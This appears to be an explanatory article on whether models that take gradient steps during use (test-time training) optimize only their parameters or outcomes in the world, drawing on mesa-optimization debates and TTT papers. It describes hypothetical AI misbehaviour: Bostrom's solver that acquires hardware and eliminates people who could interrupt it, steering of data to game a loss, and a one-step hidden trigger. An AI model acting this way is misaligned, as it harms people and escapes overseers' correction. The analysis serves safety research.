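# Optimizing internal parameters versus optimizing outcomes in the world

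## The claim and the two meanings of "optimizer"

In machine learning, optimization usually means adjusting the numbers inside a model until its predictions match some body of data. Writers on AI risk often use the word to mean choosing actions for their results. Both meanings are relevant to models that keep adjusting some of their own numbers during use, based on the input they are processing. On one view, this adjusting is optimization only in the first sense, and is therefore harmless. Whether it is optimization only in the first sense depends mostly on how the models work, but the conclusion that it is harmless needs a separate argument.

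### Weights, losses and loops

A navigation app that predicts travel times has all the relevant parts. Suppose it uses the crudest possible model, in which the minutes a trip takes equal *w* times the kilometres. The number *w* is the model's only weight; a large language model has billions of them. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and a common choice is the squared error, (*wx* − *y*)², where *x* is the distance and *y* the time the drive really took. Training means changing *w* so that the loss falls. The usual method, gradient descent, works out in which direction the loss falls fastest and moves the weight a little that way. For the squared error (halved, to get rid of a factor of two) one gradient step is

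*w* ← *w* − η (*wx* − *y*) *x*

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Say the app starts at 2 minutes per kilometre and the driver needs 9 minutes for the first 3 kilometres. The app predicted 6. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step moves *w* to 2.45, the prediction for that stretch rises to 7.35 minutes, and the squared error drops from 9 to about 2.7. Further steps on the same stretch would bring *w* close to 3.

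Nobody had to label the data, because the app can predict the travel time for a stretch of the trip and then compare the prediction with the recorded time. Researchers call such a loss self-supervised. Language models also train on a self-supervised loss, but they predict the next word of a text instead of a travel time.

During a trip, the app can take steps like this on the kilometres already driven, so that its estimate for the rest suits today's traffic. Those steps are the inner loop, and the error they reduce is the inner loss. The outer loop is a slower process that the company ran months earlier over millions of stored trips, to find the starting value of *w* and the learning rate that give the best estimates after the in-trip steps. Test-time training layers, which are parts of a language model whose weights take gradient steps as the model processes text, have the same two-loop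 structure.

All of this is parameter fitting, which means changing a model's internal numbers so that it matches data the update treats as given. Changing *w* doesn't change the fact that the drive took nine minutes. If the app also picks the route to get the driver home sooner, that is outcome optimization, which means changing outputs or actions, or the weights that produce them, because of their results. Steering, which means lowering the loss by changing the data, falls between the two. For example, an app that picks routes but is graded on the accuracy of its forecasts could improve its grade by sending everyone down a quiet road where drive times are easy to predict.

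### Solvers and agents

*Two senses of "optimizer"* (Skalse, 2019) distinguishes optimizer_1 from optimizer_2. An optimizer_1 solves a computational optimization problem. Examples are gradient descent, a SAT solver (which looks for a way to make a logical formula true) and a linear program solver (which maximizes or minimizes a linear function under linear constraints). An optimizer_2 pushes its environment in a certain direction. Examples are humans and, within the environment it runs in, a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns from rewards).

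Neither property implies the other. If someone wires a linear program solver to the controls of a simulated world, there is no reason to expect its outputs to push that world toward any particular outcome, unless the wiring is especially ingenious. A simple tabular agent, essentially a table of how well each action has worked in each situation, does come to push its world toward particular outcomes without running an optimization algorithm internally.

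Skalse was criticizing a passage in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines software that plans its own search for a solution and finds a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and eliminating the people who might interrupt it. Skalse thought this jumped from optimizer_1 to optimizer_2 without explanation. He had seen no good argument that a solver turns into an agent just by becoming powerful, and he could not think of one himself.

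Readers offered Skalse several, and two matter a great deal for models that train while in use. One commenter on his post granted that a solver will not generally rewrite itself into an agent, but pointed out that a training procedure can rewrite it from outside. A model could then be an optimizer_1 early in training and an optimizer_2 later.

The other argument reconstructs Bostrom's case step by step. A powerful solver looks for the program that will find its answer fastest. One candidate speeds up the answer by affecting the outside world, for instance by acquiring more hardware. If the solver correctly predicts real elapsed time and picks the quickest candidate, it picks that one, and so changes its environment to solve a purely computational problem. The same commenter then proposed scoring candidates with a fixed formula that estimates running time, as complexity theory does, which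 prevents this particular problem. The search is equally strong in both versions, but the score depends on real time in the first and on a formula that nothing in the world can alter in the second.

A more sweeping objection is that there is no real distinction, because a solver runs on a physical machine that changes matter in order to compute, which makes every optimizer_1 an optimizer_2 with a narrow view of its surroundings. Skalse had anticipated this by comparing a computer that solves large linear programs very fast with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from switching it off. The two are plainly different, and the first might even be the better solver. Another participant added that every running computer affects the room around it, while an optimizer_2 systematically brings about a particular state of that room. This seems right, but it does not fully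 answer the objection. Skalse himself acknowledged that how leaky the distinction is in a given case "is something that should be carefully examined".

### Selection, control and the place of the search

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) draws a similar but less sharp distinction. A selection process, such as simulated annealing (a search method that tries many candidates and gradually favors better ones), can construct any candidate, get feedback on it and try again. The quality of a candidate does not depend on what the process tried earlier, and only the final output counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, has sensors and actuators. It can follow only one path, and each decision changes which decisions are available next.

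Many systems are both. A chess program is a controller because it has to win the game it is playing, where every move affects the result, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible moves. Demski remarks that search inside a controller is the best known way to build a powerful controller. The search can only be as good as the program's model of the world, while the controller's success depends on the true consequences of its moves. He sees this as a distinction between map and territory.

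Later discussion on the same forum took that up and sorted optimization by where the search happens. Comparing routes on a street map is searching in the map, while trying a different road home each evening and keeping the fastest is searching in the territory. The procedure can be identical in both cases (trying a candidate and keeping it if it beats the best so far), so you can't tell from the algorithm alone which kind of search is happening.

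By most of Demski's criteria, an inner loop of gradient steps is selection, because it compares settings of the weights against a record, and trying one setting does not spoil the next. But he also considered defining selection as offline optimization and control as online optimization, where each result counts as it arrives. For example, he noted that one would hesitate to run gradient descent live in code that serves users, because performance can get much worse before it gets better. Test-time training does run it live. Demski thought the online/offline definition was the best he had but still found it unsatisfactory, since evolution by natural selection is surely selection yet looks more online than offline. He ended up suspecting that the two words describe two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. A model that learns while it reads supports that suspicion, because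 its updates search over weights, while its predictions count as they are made and can't be retried.

### A definition that takes in both

The word "optimizer" owes much of its current importance in AI safety to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The paper coined the term "mesa-optimization" for the situation in which a learned model is itself an optimizer. The training process is then called the base optimizer, and the model is called the mesa-optimizer.

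"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar" for elements that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle because somebody optimized it to, but it is not an optimizer itself, because it runs no search.

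The definition doesn't specify what the objective function refers to. On a natural reading of "or similar", it covers a search over values of *w* that scores each value by its error on kilometres already driven. It also covers a search over routes that scores each by predicted arrival time. The first is only an optimizer_1, while the second is an optimizer in both senses once a car follows its output. The definition excludes the tabular agent and the thermostat, which act on the world without searching internally. Demski objected to this exclusion because restricting the word to selection leaves out some powerful controllers. The problem here is that the definition covers both searches, so a researcher can truthfully announce a mesa-optimizer and leave open whether anything in it bears on outcomes.

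### The exchange over gradient descent inside transformers

A 2022 paper, summarized in the LessWrong post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, reported roughly this: gradient descent inside transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The experiments gave small transformers example pairs of *x* and *y* and had them predict *y* for a new *x*. One layer of linear self-attention (a simplified form of the component that lets a transformer combine information from different places in its input) can compute the equivalent of one gradient step on the squared error. This is the step from the travel-time example, with vectors in place of single numbers. Trained layers did this in practice, and a stack of *N* such layers behaved much like *N* steps on small linear regression tasks. These steps improve a temporary model of the examples, held in the network's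 activations, while the stored weights stay fixed.

In the comments, davidad (David A. Dalrymple) called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Someone replied that this was technically true but didn't matter much, because power-seeking and the other things people fear from optimizers depend on what function the system optimizes. If the function doesn't score outputs by their predicted real-world consequences, most of the discussion about optimizers doesn't apply.

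LawrenceC replied that davidad's usage fit the 2019 definition, which does not involve consequences. He added that reserving the word for power-seeking systems would have the odd result that the ordinary gradient descent used to train neural networks would no longer count as an optimizer. He agreed, however, that these transformers were not power-seeking.

The commenter nostalgebraist argued from the other side that the transformers fail even the 2019 definition, because they represent no objective explicitly. They compute one particular function, which happens to be the derivative of the squared error. They can't take the derivative of any function they receive, so nobody could redirect them to a different loss. Nostalgebraist thought it "vacuous" to call such a program an optimizer, since for any program one can invent a function that is at its maximum when the program does what it does.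 In reply, nostalgebraist was asked whether it would be enough if a prompt could switch a circuit between three losses, or if changing one parameter could. There may be no clear cutoff.

The most careful version of the claim comes from another commenter in this thread, who wrote that the mesa-optimizers in the paper are not consequentialists and that they optimize "the goodness of fit of an internal representation to in-context data". The result refutes the argument that networks are unlikely ever to learn an internal optimization algorithm. It does not refute the argument that training has no particular tendency to produce consequentialist optimizers, but the commenter predicted that someone would find those too, in Decision Transformers, models that generate actions from records of past actions and rewards.

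The sceptic about consequences also argued that training is unlikely to be dangerous if the *outer* loop is not connected to any mechanism that evaluates what different policies do in the real world, a condition that later formulations tend to drop. The reassurance therefore depends on facts about the whole training arrangement, which cannot be learned by inspecting the inner steps.

The paper provides only limited evidence about large language models. The LessWrong summary objected that the paper examined the mechanism only in single-layer, attention-only networks, and the paper's first author agreed in the comments that the claim held only for self-attention-only transformers and simple problems. A later critique, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, lists what a similar theory of GPT would have to explain, including how the model gets a loss function from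 a prompt in ordinary language and whether it does so for every prompt. Test-time training avoids this dispute because engineers write the gradient step and the loss into the architecture, where anyone can read them.

### Optimization that engineers put there

Dalrymple has argued that this openness is good for safety. The best reasons to expect mesa-optimizers to emerge, he said, concern performance, since a model that optimizes while it runs may generalize better. If so, we would expect engineers to be putting such optimizers into their networks on purpose, and a literature search found a fair number who were. Engineered optimization is easier to understand and control than optimization that emerges unnoticed. If it also does not reduce performance, there is no longer selection pressure for the outer loop to evolve a hidden optimizer. He was not confident that this made it a good direction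 to work on, and he said that hard-coding one optimizer does not rule out the emergence of another.

The argument is a reasonable one for knowing where the search is and what it minimizes, but it does not show that the search is confined to prediction. In one of Dalrymple's own examples, researchers built a physics predictor that solves a small optimization problem to work out contact forces, then wrapped it in a gradient-based search for the best actions from a given starting state. The researchers built both optimizations deliberately, with much the same mathematics, but the first serves to predict the physics and the second to choose actions.

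### Three safeguards and four questions

People who regard inner loops as harmless usually have three features in mind. The inner loop takes few steps, so the weights cannot move far from where the outer loop left them. The loss is local, because it scores only the prediction of the current input and doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. And the process has no access to the environment, because a gradient step can only overwrite numbers in memory. Whether each of these is true can vary from system to system. The first also depends heavily on the starting weights, which can't be inferred from the number of steps.

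Even if all three hold, they support only the conclusion that the inner loop does not optimize outcomes, not that it is harmless. An app that has fitted its weight to a quiet holiday morning will send an ambulance out too late on a working day, even though nothing in the app optimizes outcomes. In the discussion of Skalse's post, one commenter noted that a box is not safe just because it solves a formal problem and does nothing else of interest. Another argued that an optimizer_1 is enough for one familiar kind of failure, because every search has an objective, and if the objective is wrong, the system may remain competent in new situations but no longer pursue the intended goal. A system can also bring about a state of the world without doing harm, as a thermostat does.

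Four questions pin down what a given system does:

1. What does the process adjust?
2. What does the loss measure?
3. Do the data depend on the system's own outputs?
4. Does any process give credit for that dependence?

For the navigation app on a fixed route, the four answers are that the process adjusts *w*, the loss measures the error on kilometres already driven, the forecast doesn't affect the traffic, and there is therefore no dependence to give credit for. If the app chooses the route, the third answer changes, because the choice determines which travel times the app records. The fourth answer can stay the same. The gradient step still treats each recorded time as a constant, even though the app's advice helped to produce it, so no step moves *w* toward making the roads more predictable. But suppose the company tests fifty versions of the app on real drivers and keeps the one with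 the smallest average error. A version that happens to favour roads with predictable travel times now has an advantage, so the company's selection rewards an effect that the gradient steps ignored.

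## Fitting weights to a text that is already there

The view that inner loops only fit parameters is strongest when a model processes a finished text that someone else wrote. The model's predictions about page 40 of a novel cannot change page 40, so if the inner loss falls, this is because the weights changed. Two designs for test-time training work this way. In the older one, individual layers each train a small model of their own. In the newer one, end-to-end test-time training (TTT-E2E), part of the network itself trains on the prompt.

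### A layer that trains a small model

A language model needs a way to use what came earlier in a text. In a transformer, attention keeps an entry for every earlier token (a word or part of a word) and scans all of them for each new token, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. A recurrent network compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size, which keeps the computation per token constant but loses detail. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a recurrent layer whose state is itself a small model with weights *W*, updated by gradient steps. They reasoned that training already compresses a large body of text into a language model's weights, so it should also be a good way to compress a single document.

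The layer receives each token as a vector *x*, a list of numbers that earlier parts of the network have computed. It multiplies *x* by three matrices, called projections, to get a key, a value and a query:

*k* = θ_K *x*,  *v* = θ_V *x*,  *q* = θ_Q *x*

The small model *f* has to predict the value from the key. The inner loss is its squared error, and the layer takes a gradient step on that loss:

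ℓ(*W*) = ‖*f*(*k*; *W*) − *v*‖²

*W* ← *W* − η ∇ℓ(*W*)

The layer then runs the query through the updated model and passes the result, *z* = *f*(*q*; *W*), to the rest of the network. An NVIDIA primer calls the two operations "update" and "apply". On the usual interpretation, the update step stores a key-value pair in *W*, and the apply step uses the query to look something up there.

In a simple example, every vector is a single number and *f* multiplies its input by *W*. *W* starts at 0, the key is 1, the value is 2 and the learning rate is 0.25. The model predicts 0, so the loss is 4. The gradient is 2(*Wk* − *v*)*k* = −4 (this loss has no factor of one half, unlike the one for the navigation app), so the first step moves *W* to 1 and reduces the loss to 1. A second step on the same pair moves *W* to 1.5 and reduces the loss to 0.25. The key and value haven't changed, but a query of 1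 now produces 1.5 instead of 0.

Suppose the same key appears later in the text with a value of −1. The model predicts 1.5, which is 2.5 too high, and one step lowers *W* to 0.25, so the new pair partly overwrites the old one. *ParaTTT* (2026) points out that for a linear *f*, this step is exactly the update of DeltaNet, a recurrent network whose designers can describe it without mentioning training at test time.

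The inner step changes *W* and leaves the projections alone. If it could also change θ_V, it could trivially reach zero loss by turning every value into zero and predicting zero, which would be a small-scale form of steering inside the network. Lower layers do affect an upper layer's keys and values, because they compute the vectors those come from, partly with their own updated weights. But each layer has its own loss, whose inner gradient goes only to that layer's *W*, so the inner steps in lower layers do not optimize those vectors to be easier to predict.

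The outer loop uses ordinary language-model training to set the projections and, in practice, the starting value of *W* and a learning rate that varies from token to token. Its gradients pass back through the inner updates, but the inner loss isn't part of the outer loss. Sun and colleagues describe this as learning the self-supervised task itself, because the projections define the reconstruction problem and training adjusts them to help the whole network predict the next token.

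The tested networks had up to 1.3 billion parameters. The new layers matched or beat both a strong transformer and Mamba, a modern recurrent network, on perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token under the model's prediction, so lower is better). The version with a linear *f* kept improving as the context grew to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba stopped improving after 16,000.

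### Training the network on its prompt

Predicting a value from a key is an indirect way to get better at predicting text. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) objects that the first task is not guaranteed to be relevant to the second. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) had already avoided this problem in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* by training directly on text prediction. In their method, TTT-E2E, the inner loss is the loss on the next token of the prompt, measured at the output of the whole network. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1/4, the loss for that token is log 4, or about 1.39. At a probability of 1/2, it is about 0.69.

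A transformer is a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. TTT-E2E updates only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. Tandon and colleagues froze the attention layers and some other layers because updating them in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. They also gave each updated block a second MLP that stays fixed, to preserve knowledge from the original training. In their 760-million-parameter model with 24 blocks, updating one or three blocks was not enough for the model to benefit from long texts the way a model with full attention does. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve worked about as well.

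With a prompt of 128K tokens, the model works through batches of 1K. It predicts each token in the first batch from the tokens before it, compares its predictions with the tokens that really come next, averages the gradients and takes one step:

*W*_i = *W*_{i−1} − η · (average over batch *i* of ∇ℓ_t(*W*_{i−1}))

Then it goes on to the second batch with the new weights. By the end it has taken about 128 steps. The attention layers look back at most 8K tokens, so the updated MLPs do most of the work of carrying information from further back. (The method also takes steps on text that the model itself writes, which is a different situation from reading a prompt.)

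The largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. A similar transformer with the same 8K attention window but no test-time training had the worst loss of all the designs at a context of 128K tokens. Adding TTT-E2E gave the best loss, slightly better than full attention over the whole text. The margin over full attention stayed about the same as the context grew from 8K to 128K, whereas the recurrent networks in the comparison fell behind. TTT-E2E also processed a 128K prompt 2.7 times faster than full attention did. However, at a context of 8K, where most training usually happens, training with TTT-E2E was 3.4 times slower than with full attention.

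Despite its good average loss, TTT-E2E was very poor at retrieving specific details. Tandon and colleagues ran a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model has to retrieve a short string from a long, unrelated passage. At 128K tokens, full attention scored 0.99 on pass-key retrieval, TTT-E2E scored 0.06, and the plain transformer with the 8K window scored 0.07. The 128 gradient steps TTT-E2E took on the passage had therefore not improved this kind of recall. The researchers attributed this to compression, which drops details that look irrelevant, as the needle is designed to. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) makes the general point that a model can lower its average loss without getting better at retrieval.

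### How far ahead a local step looks

Both inner losses can fairly be called local, since one scores a key-value pair from the current token and the other scores tokens the model has just read. That description doesn't fit the outer loop, which adjusts the inner steps according to how well the model predicts after taking them.

In the navigation app example, suppose the weight starts at 2 minutes per kilometre and the first kilometre takes 3 minutes. With half the squared error as the loss, one step at learning rate η moves the weight to 2 + η, so a rate of 1 would fit the first kilometre perfectly. If slow traffic usually persists, the second kilometre also takes 3 minutes, and the best rate is 1. If delays are usually one-offs, the second kilometre takes 2 minutes, and the best rate is 0, because any adjustment makes the next forecast worse. If the company's stored trips contain equal numbers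 of both kinds, the outer loop settles on 0.5. The inner loss on the first kilometre is the same in all three cases, but the learning rate differs because the outer loop fitted it to the second kilometre.

TTT-E2E works on this principle with billions of weights. Its outer loss averages the loss on each batch, measured with the weights the model has when it gets there:

*L*(*W*_0) = average over batches *i* of the loss on batch *i* with weights *W*_{i−1}

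Because *W*_{i−1} results from all the earlier steps, the gradient of *L* has to pass back through those steps, which means taking gradients of gradients. The outer loop's gradient therefore includes the effect that a step on batch 3 has on predictions in batch 90. The outer loop uses this gradient to change the weights those steps start from.

Tandon and colleagues tested how much this matters in a toy model with no attention, so that inner steps were its only memory. They trained the starting weights in two ways, either as usual, ignoring that the weights would change during use, or to minimize the loss after the inner steps. The first version did only slightly better than a model with no memory of earlier tokens, while the second came close to full attention. The difference came from the starting weights, since both versions used the same inner loss and the same kind and number of inner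 steps.

The effect showed up in the 3-billion-parameter models too, before they had taken any inner steps. Over the first thousand tokens, TTT-E2E performs the same computation as the full-attention model with different weights, yet its loss was already lower. The researchers' intuition, which seems plausible, is that ordinary weights have to work well on every token that might come later, while weights that will soon be updated only have to work well on the current batch. This also implies that the outer loop had trained the model to depend on its own future updates.

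A model can adapt to a text without an explicit inner loss. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, built a transformer that pauses after each window of text and makes extra passes over it to refine its stored keys and values. These passes have no loss of their own and cannot change the predictions for the window they process, so training can reward them only for their effect on predictions in later windows. With one extra pass, a 1.2-billion-parameter model needed 2.1 times less context than the ordinary model to reach the same loss on unfamiliar code. It did worse than the ordinary model in the first window, before any pause.

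So a "local loss" in the inner loop doesn't guarantee that the resulting computation is concerned only with the present input. A process that shapes present steps for later benefit sounds rather like planning, and someone who relied on locality alone would have reason to worry. What keeps TTT-E2E on the parameter-fitting side is its training data. Call the first weight of the navigation app *w*_0, its weight after one step *w*_1, and the time for the second kilometre *y*_2. The second forecast error ℓ_2 depends on *w*_1 and on *y*_2, so in principle a change to *w*_0 can affect it in two ways:

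dℓ_2/d*w*_0 = (∂ℓ_2/∂*w*_1)(d*w*_1/d*w*_0) + (∂ℓ_2/∂*y*_2)(d*y*_2/d*w*_0)

The first term is the credit that passes through the inner step. The second would be credit for changing how long the drive takes. The second term is zero on stored trips because their times were recorded before the app made any forecast. TTT-E2E trained on filtered web pages and books, which are just as fixed. Later predictions can give an earlier step credit for leaving better weights behind, but not for making the rest of the book easier to predict.

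Whether training gives a model credit for influencing what gets scored depends on the outer loop's data, so this can change while the inner loop stays the same. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) gives two possible outer losses for a model that takes gradient steps on reasoning text before it answers a question. One is the log-probability of a fixed correct answer, and the other is a reward for answers that the model samples after the steps. With the reward, the model's own outputs determine what the outer loop scores, and training gives credit for that.

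### Better fits and worse models

The strongest evidence that inner losses are a poor guide to what a model does comes from *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether key-value layers work by memorizing pairs and looking them up. If they do, a closer fit between keys and values should help, or at least do no harm.

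Liu and colleagues first took trained models and increased the number of inner gradient steps during use. The inner loss fell, as expected, but performance got steadily worse, both in a language model and in a model that generates new views of a scene from a few images. The scalar example shows how this can happen. Going from one step to two reduced the loss from 1 to 0.25, but it also changed the output for a query of 1 from 1 to 1.5. If the rest of the network has learned to work with an output of 1, the change to 1.5 disrupts it, even though 1.5 fits better. Liu and colleagues explain their result similarly, as a mismatch between how the model ran in training and in the test.

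Given that explanation, the experiment doesn't show that extra steps would hurt a design built around them, and there is evidence that they can help. *GradMem* (2026) describes a model that writes a context into a small memory by gradient descent on a loss that measures how well the whole model can reconstruct the context. On a task of retrieving values by their keys, the model with one writing step did about as well as the linear layer of Sun and colleagues. With more steps, it had the best results in the comparison, even though its memory held only 1,024 numbers and the linear layer held about 17,000.

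In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues retrained three models from scratch with the sign of the inner gradient reversed, so that every inner step *raised* the inner loss. The models were a 760-million-parameter language model, the view-generation model and an image classifier.

| Task and measure | Gradient descent | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, perplexity (lower is better) | 16.43 | 16.19 |
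| View generation, PSNR in decibels (higher is better) | 25.94 | 25.85 |
| Image classification, accuracy (higher is better) | 79.34% | 79.61% |

PSNR measures how closely a generated image matches the real one. The differences are small in all three rows, and in two of them the models that kept making their fit worse did slightly better. In another test, the researchers used the key in place of the query when reading from the layer. That ought to ruin a lookup system, but it also made little difference.

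The models in these experiments used a dot product, −*v* · *f*(*k*), as their inner loss instead of the squared error, which helps explain the ascent result. This loss falls as the output moves further in the direction of the value. With single numbers, a key of 1, a value of 2 and a rate of 0.25, each descent step adds 0.5 to *W*, even after *W* has passed 2. Each ascent step subtracts 0.5. If both runs start at zero, their weights differ only in sign, and a later layer can undo the difference by learning a minus sign. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) proves that, for inner models with a linear final layer, ascent and descent give identical outputs if one also flips the signs of that layer's starting weights and of the readout. Equal scores after retraining are therefore what one would expect if the two models had learned the same computation, so they can't show that the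 layers store nothing.

The squared error has no such symmetry. In the original example, ascent from *W* = 0 raises the loss from 4 to 9 and then to 20.25, with *W* moving away from the target ever faster. Hu trained a small eight-way classifier with this loss, three times with each sign. Descent reached 79.5% accuracy and ascent reached 70.4%, which is still far better than guessing.

Hu also tested what the inner updates do in finished models, using two released language models of the kind Sun and colleagues designed and about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*. Stopping the updates multiplied perplexity by 4.2 in one model and 4.5 in the other. Reversing their sign without retraining multiplied it by 203 and 135. These models clearly rely on the inner updates and on their learned direction. But removing only the part of the gradient that comes from the layer's current prediction raised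 perplexity by just 3% or so. In the simple linear layer, that part lets a new value overwrite an old one. One novel, which the models may have seen in training, is a limited test of how they revise facts, so the 3% figure is only weak evidence.

### Gradient steps as attention

Liu and colleagues' own account is that these layers are a form of linear attention. In attention, each earlier token contributes its value to the output, weighted by how well its key matches the current query. Linear attention omits the softmax, the function that ordinary attention uses to turn the matches into weights that add up to one. With single numbers, the output after three tokens is

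*z* = *q* (*k*_1 *v*_1 + *k*_2 *v*_2 + *k*_3 *v*_3)

Sun and colleagues had already shown that their layer produces this when *f* is linear, *W* starts at 0, every gradient is taken at that starting point and the learning rate is 1/2. Each gradient is then −2*kv*, so each token adds *kv* to *W*. Multiplying the sum by the query gives the formula above.

Liu and colleagues extended the result to deeper inner models and to gradient descent with momentum, as long as the inner model's final layer is linear and has no bias term. The final weights are then the starting weights plus a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, and the output is a transformed query multiplied by that sum. In the general case, the "keys" and "values" in the formula are also transformed and can depend on what the layer has already processed, so this is linear attention only in a loose sense. The researchers then simplified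 the language model one component at a time and found that most of the inner training components contributed little. Updating only the last layer of the inner model improved perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93, and reducing the model to plain linear attention gave 16.80.

The 2022 experiments on transformers showed that linear self-attention can carry out a gradient step. Here engineers wrote a gradient step into the layer, and the result was a kind of linear attention. Both descriptions fit the same arithmetic, so we learn no more about the layer's safety by calling it "only attention" than by calling it an optimizer.

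Liu and colleagues studied only key-value losses, in two families of models. They set aside methods like TTT-E2E, whose inner loss is the next-token loss itself, so their work provides no evidence that TTT-E2E would still work with gradient ascent. Moving the inner loss closer to the real task does seem to help. When Tandon and colleagues replaced the layer-by-layer reconstruction losses in a 760-million-parameter model with the next-token loss, the test loss fell from 2.819 to 2.806, and they regard differences of 0.001 as noise. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses an intermediate approach for models that have already been trained, deriving the inner target from the model's internal state at the next token. On a benchmark of questions about long documents, this improved one model's score by 5.6 points and another's by 3.7, compared with the same models without it.

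Even in TTT-E2E, the inner loss leaves out much of what the model can and cannot do. The 3-billion-parameter model predicted books slightly better than a full-attention model but could hardly ever find a pass-key. In the key-value models, the inner loss could rise at every step while the model performed as well as before. An auditor who watched only the inner loss would learn little about what either model can do and could not use it to show that the model's abilities are narrow or harmless.

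The argument that neither loop optimizes outcomes in the world rests on the prompt and the training corpus, which stay the same whatever the direction or number of inner gradient steps. It therefore holds even if the inner loss is uninformative. Because the text doesn't depend on the model's outputs, neither loop can reward the model for influencing it. Checking this for a particular model would require finding out where the texts in both loops came from.

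## What a limited number of gradient steps can do

Even on a fixed text, a model that updates its weights may behave differently afterwards. The usual reassurance, that the inner loop takes only a few steps, limits how far the weights can move from those the outer loop has already tested, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will then behave.

### How far the weights can move

Each step of gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate times the length of the gradient. If the gradient is never longer than *G*, then *T* steps at learning rate η move the weights by at most ηTG:

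‖*W*_T − *W*_0‖ ≤ ηTG

If the learning rate is 0.001 and the software limits each gradient to a length of at most 1, one step moves the weights by at most 0.001 and ten steps by at most 0.01. The actual distance is often shorter because steps can partly cancel out.

The effect of such a move on the output depends on the rest of the system. In the navigation app, a change of 0.01 minutes per kilometre alters the forecast by about two seconds for a 3-kilometre drive and by 10 minutes for a 1,000-kilometre drive. Later layers in a network can amplify a change just as the longer distance does. If three layers each multiply their input by 10, a move of 0.01 in an earlier weight changes the output by 10. If a program then compares the output with a cutoff, a much smaller move can flip a decision.

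So a bound on behaviour also requires *S*, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in the weights. The output then changes by at most *S*ηTG. In this example *S* is 1,000. It depends on the weights that the outer loop has chosen, so the number of inner steps doesn't determine it.

Even with a tiny learning rate, one gradient step can change the output substantially, because amplifying a parameter's effect on the output can also enlarge the gradient. Suppose the output is 1,000*w*, *w* starts at 0 and the target is 10. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is −10 × 1,000 = −10,000. A single step with a learning rate of one millionth moves *w* to 0.01, which changes the output from 0 to 10.

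### One step as any learning algorithm

In principle, an outer loop could prepare a network to do almost anything with one gradient step, according to a theorem in *Meta-Learning and Universality* (Finn and Levine, 2017). The theorem concerns model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), in which the outer loop trains only the starting weights, so that one or a few ordinary gradient steps on a new task's examples lead to good predictions. TTT-E2E prepares its starting weights on the same principle.

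A learning algorithm, for this purpose, is any rule that takes some training examples and a new input and returns a prediction. The theorem is that for any continuous rule of this kind there is a network, with suitable starting weights, that approximates the rule as closely as one likes after a single gradient step on the examples. With several examples, the rule must not depend on their order. The result has three main conditions:

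- The network must be deep enough. The proof uses ReLU layers, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.
- The network needs an extra learned input that the gradient step itself changes. Without it, the construction treats the training input and the new input too symmetrically to represent every rule.
- It must be possible to recover the correct answer from the gradient of the loss. The squared error and the usual loss of language models qualify. The absolute error does not, because its gradient only shows whether the prediction was too high or too low.

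A toy version with one adjustable weight illustrates the proof. The weight *w* starts at 0, and the later layers, which stay fixed, pass it through unchanged as long as it is practically zero. The correct answer is 9, so the gradient of half the squared error is −9, and a step at learning rate 0.001 moves *w* to 0.009. Once *w* has moved away from zero, the later layers instead multiply it by 1,000 to recover the 9 and then apply whatever function the outer loop has built into them.

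The full proof also has to keep track of the training input *x* and the new input *x*\*. One step on one example can change a weight matrix only by the product of two lists of numbers, a so-called rank-1 change, which can't hold much. Finn and Levine therefore stacked *N* layers, whose combined effect can change in *N* such ways at once. Information about *x* travels forward through these layers, information about the answer *y* travels back with the gradient, and the weight changes combine the two. When the updated network processes *x*\*, the stack produces

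−η Σ_i *A*_i *e*(*y*) *k*_i(*x*, *x*\*)

Here *e*(*y*) is the information the gradient carried about the answer. In the simplest version of the proof, *k*_i is 1 if the pair (*x*, *x*\*) matches the *i*-th entry in a long list of possible values and 0 otherwise, and the matrix *A*_i labels the answer with the number *i*. The sum then identifies the training input, the answer and the new input, and the last layers can compute any continuous function of all three.

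The learning rate only has to be nonzero, and the derivation even assumes it is small enough to ignore terms in η². Finn and Levine note that the construction works even when the gradient points in the wrong direction, so the step doesn't have to improve the fit. The step records the example in the weights, and the fixed layers do the rest of the computation.

A limit of one step therefore cannot by itself rule out any particular behaviour after the step. An outer loop could in principle prepare an app that forecasts normally until a driver's first kilometre takes exactly 9 minutes, and then sends everyone to the ferry. But the theorem shows only that suitable starting weights exist, which is no reason to expect training to find them. Finn and Levine call their proof simple but inefficient. If *x* and *x*\* are single numbers with 100 possible values each, there are 10,000 pairs to tell apart,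 and the construction needs about one layer for each pair.

Their experiments are closer to what training actually produces. In one, a network had to infer a cubic polynomial from 40 points with a single gradient step. The researchers kept the network at about 40,000 parameters and varied its depth from one to five hidden layers. Deeper networks did clearly better, but networks given the polynomial's coefficients directly gained nothing from a second hidden layer. So the extra depth seems to have helped with learning from the points, as the theorem would suggest.

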